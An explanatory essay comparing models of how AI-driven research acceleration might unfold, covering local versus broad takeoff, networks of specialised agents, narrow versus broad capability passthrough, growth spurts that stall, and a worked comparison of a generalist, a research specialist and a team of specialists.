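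Yudkowsky thought an AI could make most of its gains internally, without waiting for others' inventions. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether one party would pull far ahead, and much less about whether AI could transform the world quickly.

AI progress since then has been less local than Yudkowsky expected. General ability came from increasingly large training runs at several companies, which learned from one another's publications and hired one another's staff. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than his position in the debate implied. But frontier training has become so expensive that only a few companies can compete, whereas participation in the Industrial Revolution was broad.

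This record comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and a small lead would matter more if research sped up. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and automation makes its research twelve times faster. When its competitor automates research six months later, the leader will be ahead by what used to be six years of work. The competitor could narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods, but only if they leak or the leader publishes them. A growing gap between one company's internal models and everyone else's would favour Yudkowsky's view. METR's finding that Anthropic accelerated more than the public frontier might be an early sign of this, or the company might have been catching up.

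A laboratory would also have to get by without much outside help. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee doubts that it could, noting that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for the light bulb. That kind of trial and error needs equipment and other people's cooperation. Bostrom told Lee that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This might work for some inventions, but nobody knows whether it would for advanced chips.

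Improving software requires much less from outsiders than building more chip factories, which involves suppliers, builders and customers across the economy. One laboratory could plausibly drive the software feedback loop alone, especially if the software runs on chips it already has. Each side may therefore be right about a different feedback loop.

### General ability from many systems

Other researchers think the improving system will consist of many AIs from the start. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler observed that AI research is already a set of separate tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, training models and testing them. Developers can automate each task with its own AI service, and better services speed up the development of the next ones. The technology as a whole improves recursively, although no single system rewrites itself, knows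 every field or pursues a long-term goal. Once one of the services can develop new services on request, together they can cover any job that people want done.

Drexler based this on how engineers organise work, and some of it describes current practice well. Companies use AI systems to filter training data, write code and speed up calculations, and people connect the steps. But he emphasised separate, specialised services, and since 2019 developers have mostly moved towards general models. A single language model now writes the code, runs the experiment and summarises the result. Even AlphaEvolve, which does the narrow job of improving algorithms, relies on Google's general Gemini models. A research process can therefore be divided into modules even if the same general model performs most of them.

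*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers the hypothesis that general AI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. One agent may have access to a database, another may be good at statistics, and a third may divide a request into parts and send each part to an agent that can do it. This might happen partly because customers won't pay for the most capable model to do simple work such as sorting invoices. The combined system could have abilities that nobody tested for, since developers usually evaluate models one at a time. In experiments with small teams of agents, adding more sometimes improved results and sometimes made them worse, so a large collection of agents won't necessarily become general.

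Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go furthest in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, calling the vision of a single vast mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and writing and bureaucracy coordinated work that no participant fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the system's role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from intelligence "growing like a city" as billions of people interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

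They describe how such growth might happen. An agent with a hard problem starts copies of itself, gives each one a different part and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck starts its own group, which disbands after solving that part. They argue that agents need institutions with well-defined roles for this to work on a large scale, just as a court needs a judge and a jury regardless of who fills those roles.

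Their experimental evidence comes from individual models. In a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved hard problems by producing something like a debate, in which different viewpoints questioned and corrected one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy improved. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational.

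This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, at least in those two models, but it is weaker evidence for the case for many minds, because every participant in the debate ran on the same weights. If one model can supply all the viewpoints, a single general model may be enough. The historical examples also don't settle how fast an explosion would be, since the changes they describe took centuries or much longer. Evans and colleagues say that the explosion "is already here", which can't mean that years of AI progress now take months. A social explosion in their sense could happen without an intelligence explosion in the usual sense.

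### When only some abilities accelerate

The system that improves AI might also be much less than general. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes them useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into the research. In their model, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't include broad capability.

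Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The passthrough may shrink as algorithms improve. Its percentage change for each 1% gain in efficiency, called a superelasticity, is then negative. Broad capability accelerates only if the combined strength of the research loops plus the superelasticity is greater than 1.

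Suppose the loops have a combined strength of 1.2, enough for efficiency to accelerate. After ten doublings of efficiency, the results would be:

| Superelasticity | Growth rate of efficiency | Passthrough | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times the original | Unchanged | 4 times the original |
| −0.1 | 4 times the original | One-half | 2 times the original |
| −0.3 | 4 times the original | One-eighth | Half the original |

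In the last row, AI research is advancing quickly while AI's progress at everything else has slowed. Someone who watched only the research would report an intelligence explosion, even though progress in hospitals and law firms would look stagnant.

Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity of AI capability in general is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen fairly steadily with each multiplication of computing power. But the index favours tasks with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about work that is harder to check. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to software, games and mathematics, which also provide quick and reliable feedback. It might produce solutions to famous mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, while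 fields that depend on slow or ambiguous results changed little.

The gains could still spread. A narrow system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. Its developer could use that algorithm to teach models medicine or law, which would raise the passthrough. However, the same system might be good at small, measurable improvements and bad at such discoveries. If models began to need less data or practice to learn an unfamiliar job, that would be a sign of spreading, but higher programming scores would not.

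One scientist at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). It is less certain that such a model could improve models in every field. To improve a model's medical advice, a researcher has to recognise good medical advice, or get help from someone who can. A system with no knowledge outside AI research could make models cheaper to run but would have trouble judging whether their medical advice had improved.

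### Growth spurts

An acceleration in AI research might also end early if AI improves only one of two necessary processes, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose each process needs 50 units of computing power, and AI repeatedly halves the amount the second one needs. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.25 and about 53. The first halving makes the system 33% more efficient, and the next three add 20%, 11% and 6%. Overall efficiency can't double however good the second process becomes, because the first still needs 50 units.

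The feedback weakens at the same time. Once the second process needs almost no resources, improving it further barely makes the system more capable, and so barely better at research. A loop that accelerates at first can therefore stop accelerating.

A spurt can still be large. If AI can improve processes that account for 99% of the cost, efficiency could rise almost 100-fold before it stalls. At a recent pace of tenfold a year, from better software and more computing power combined, that gain would take about two years. If it took only a few months, it would count as an intelligence explosion in the broader sense, though a brief one.

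During the rapid phase, a graph of overall efficiency would look much the same whether or not a stall was coming. A breakdown of computing use would be more informative. If all the efficiency gains came from the code that runs finished models, and testing new designs still took as much computing power as before, that testing would eventually limit progress. Progress would accelerate again only if AI also learned to reduce the computing power needed for testing.

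### Three systems compared

Imagine that all human intellectual work consists of 100 fields, one of which is AI research, and compare three systems. The generalist equals the experts in the other 99 fields but can do only 30% of the work in AI research. The research specialist can do 95% of the work in AI research but falls short of the experts everywhere else. The team has a separate specialist for each field, including that same research specialist, and a coordinating agent that divides up the work. If each system does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their normal speed, the comparison looks like this:

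| System | Expert level outside AI research | Greatest speed-up of AI research | Could it start the software loop? | Could it match all human work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 99 of 99 fields | 1.4-fold | Unlikely | Nearly |
| Research specialist | 0 of 99 fields | 20-fold | Yes, if returns are high enough | No |
| Team | 99 of 99 fields | 20-fold | Yes, on the same condition | Nearly, if its members work well together |

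The generalist is the most useful of the three to most customers but the least useful to an AI laboratory. Running more copies wouldn't help the laboratory, because people would still do 70% of the research. The generalist could contribute to an intelligence explosion more slowly, by earning money for chips and automating work throughout the economy. It also falls just short of the breadth claim, which requires matching experts in every field, including AI research.

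The research specialist could start an intelligence explosion without being general AI. Its 20-fold limit would rise if its successors took over the remaining 5% of the work. The passthrough would determine whether the result eventually matched human work in the other 99 fields.

The team of specialists could do almost everything, although no member is general. Its weakness is work that crosses fields. Suppose a project requires 20 handovers between specialists, and each one passes on everything important 98% of the time. The project then has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of being completed without losing anything important, and only a 36% chance if each handover succeeds 95% of the time. One model with all the relevant knowledge would avoid many of these handovers, which is the best practical argument for a general model. To find out whether the team could match human work, researchers would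 have to test it on whole projects that cross several fields, because testing each specialist separately wouldn't reveal these losses.
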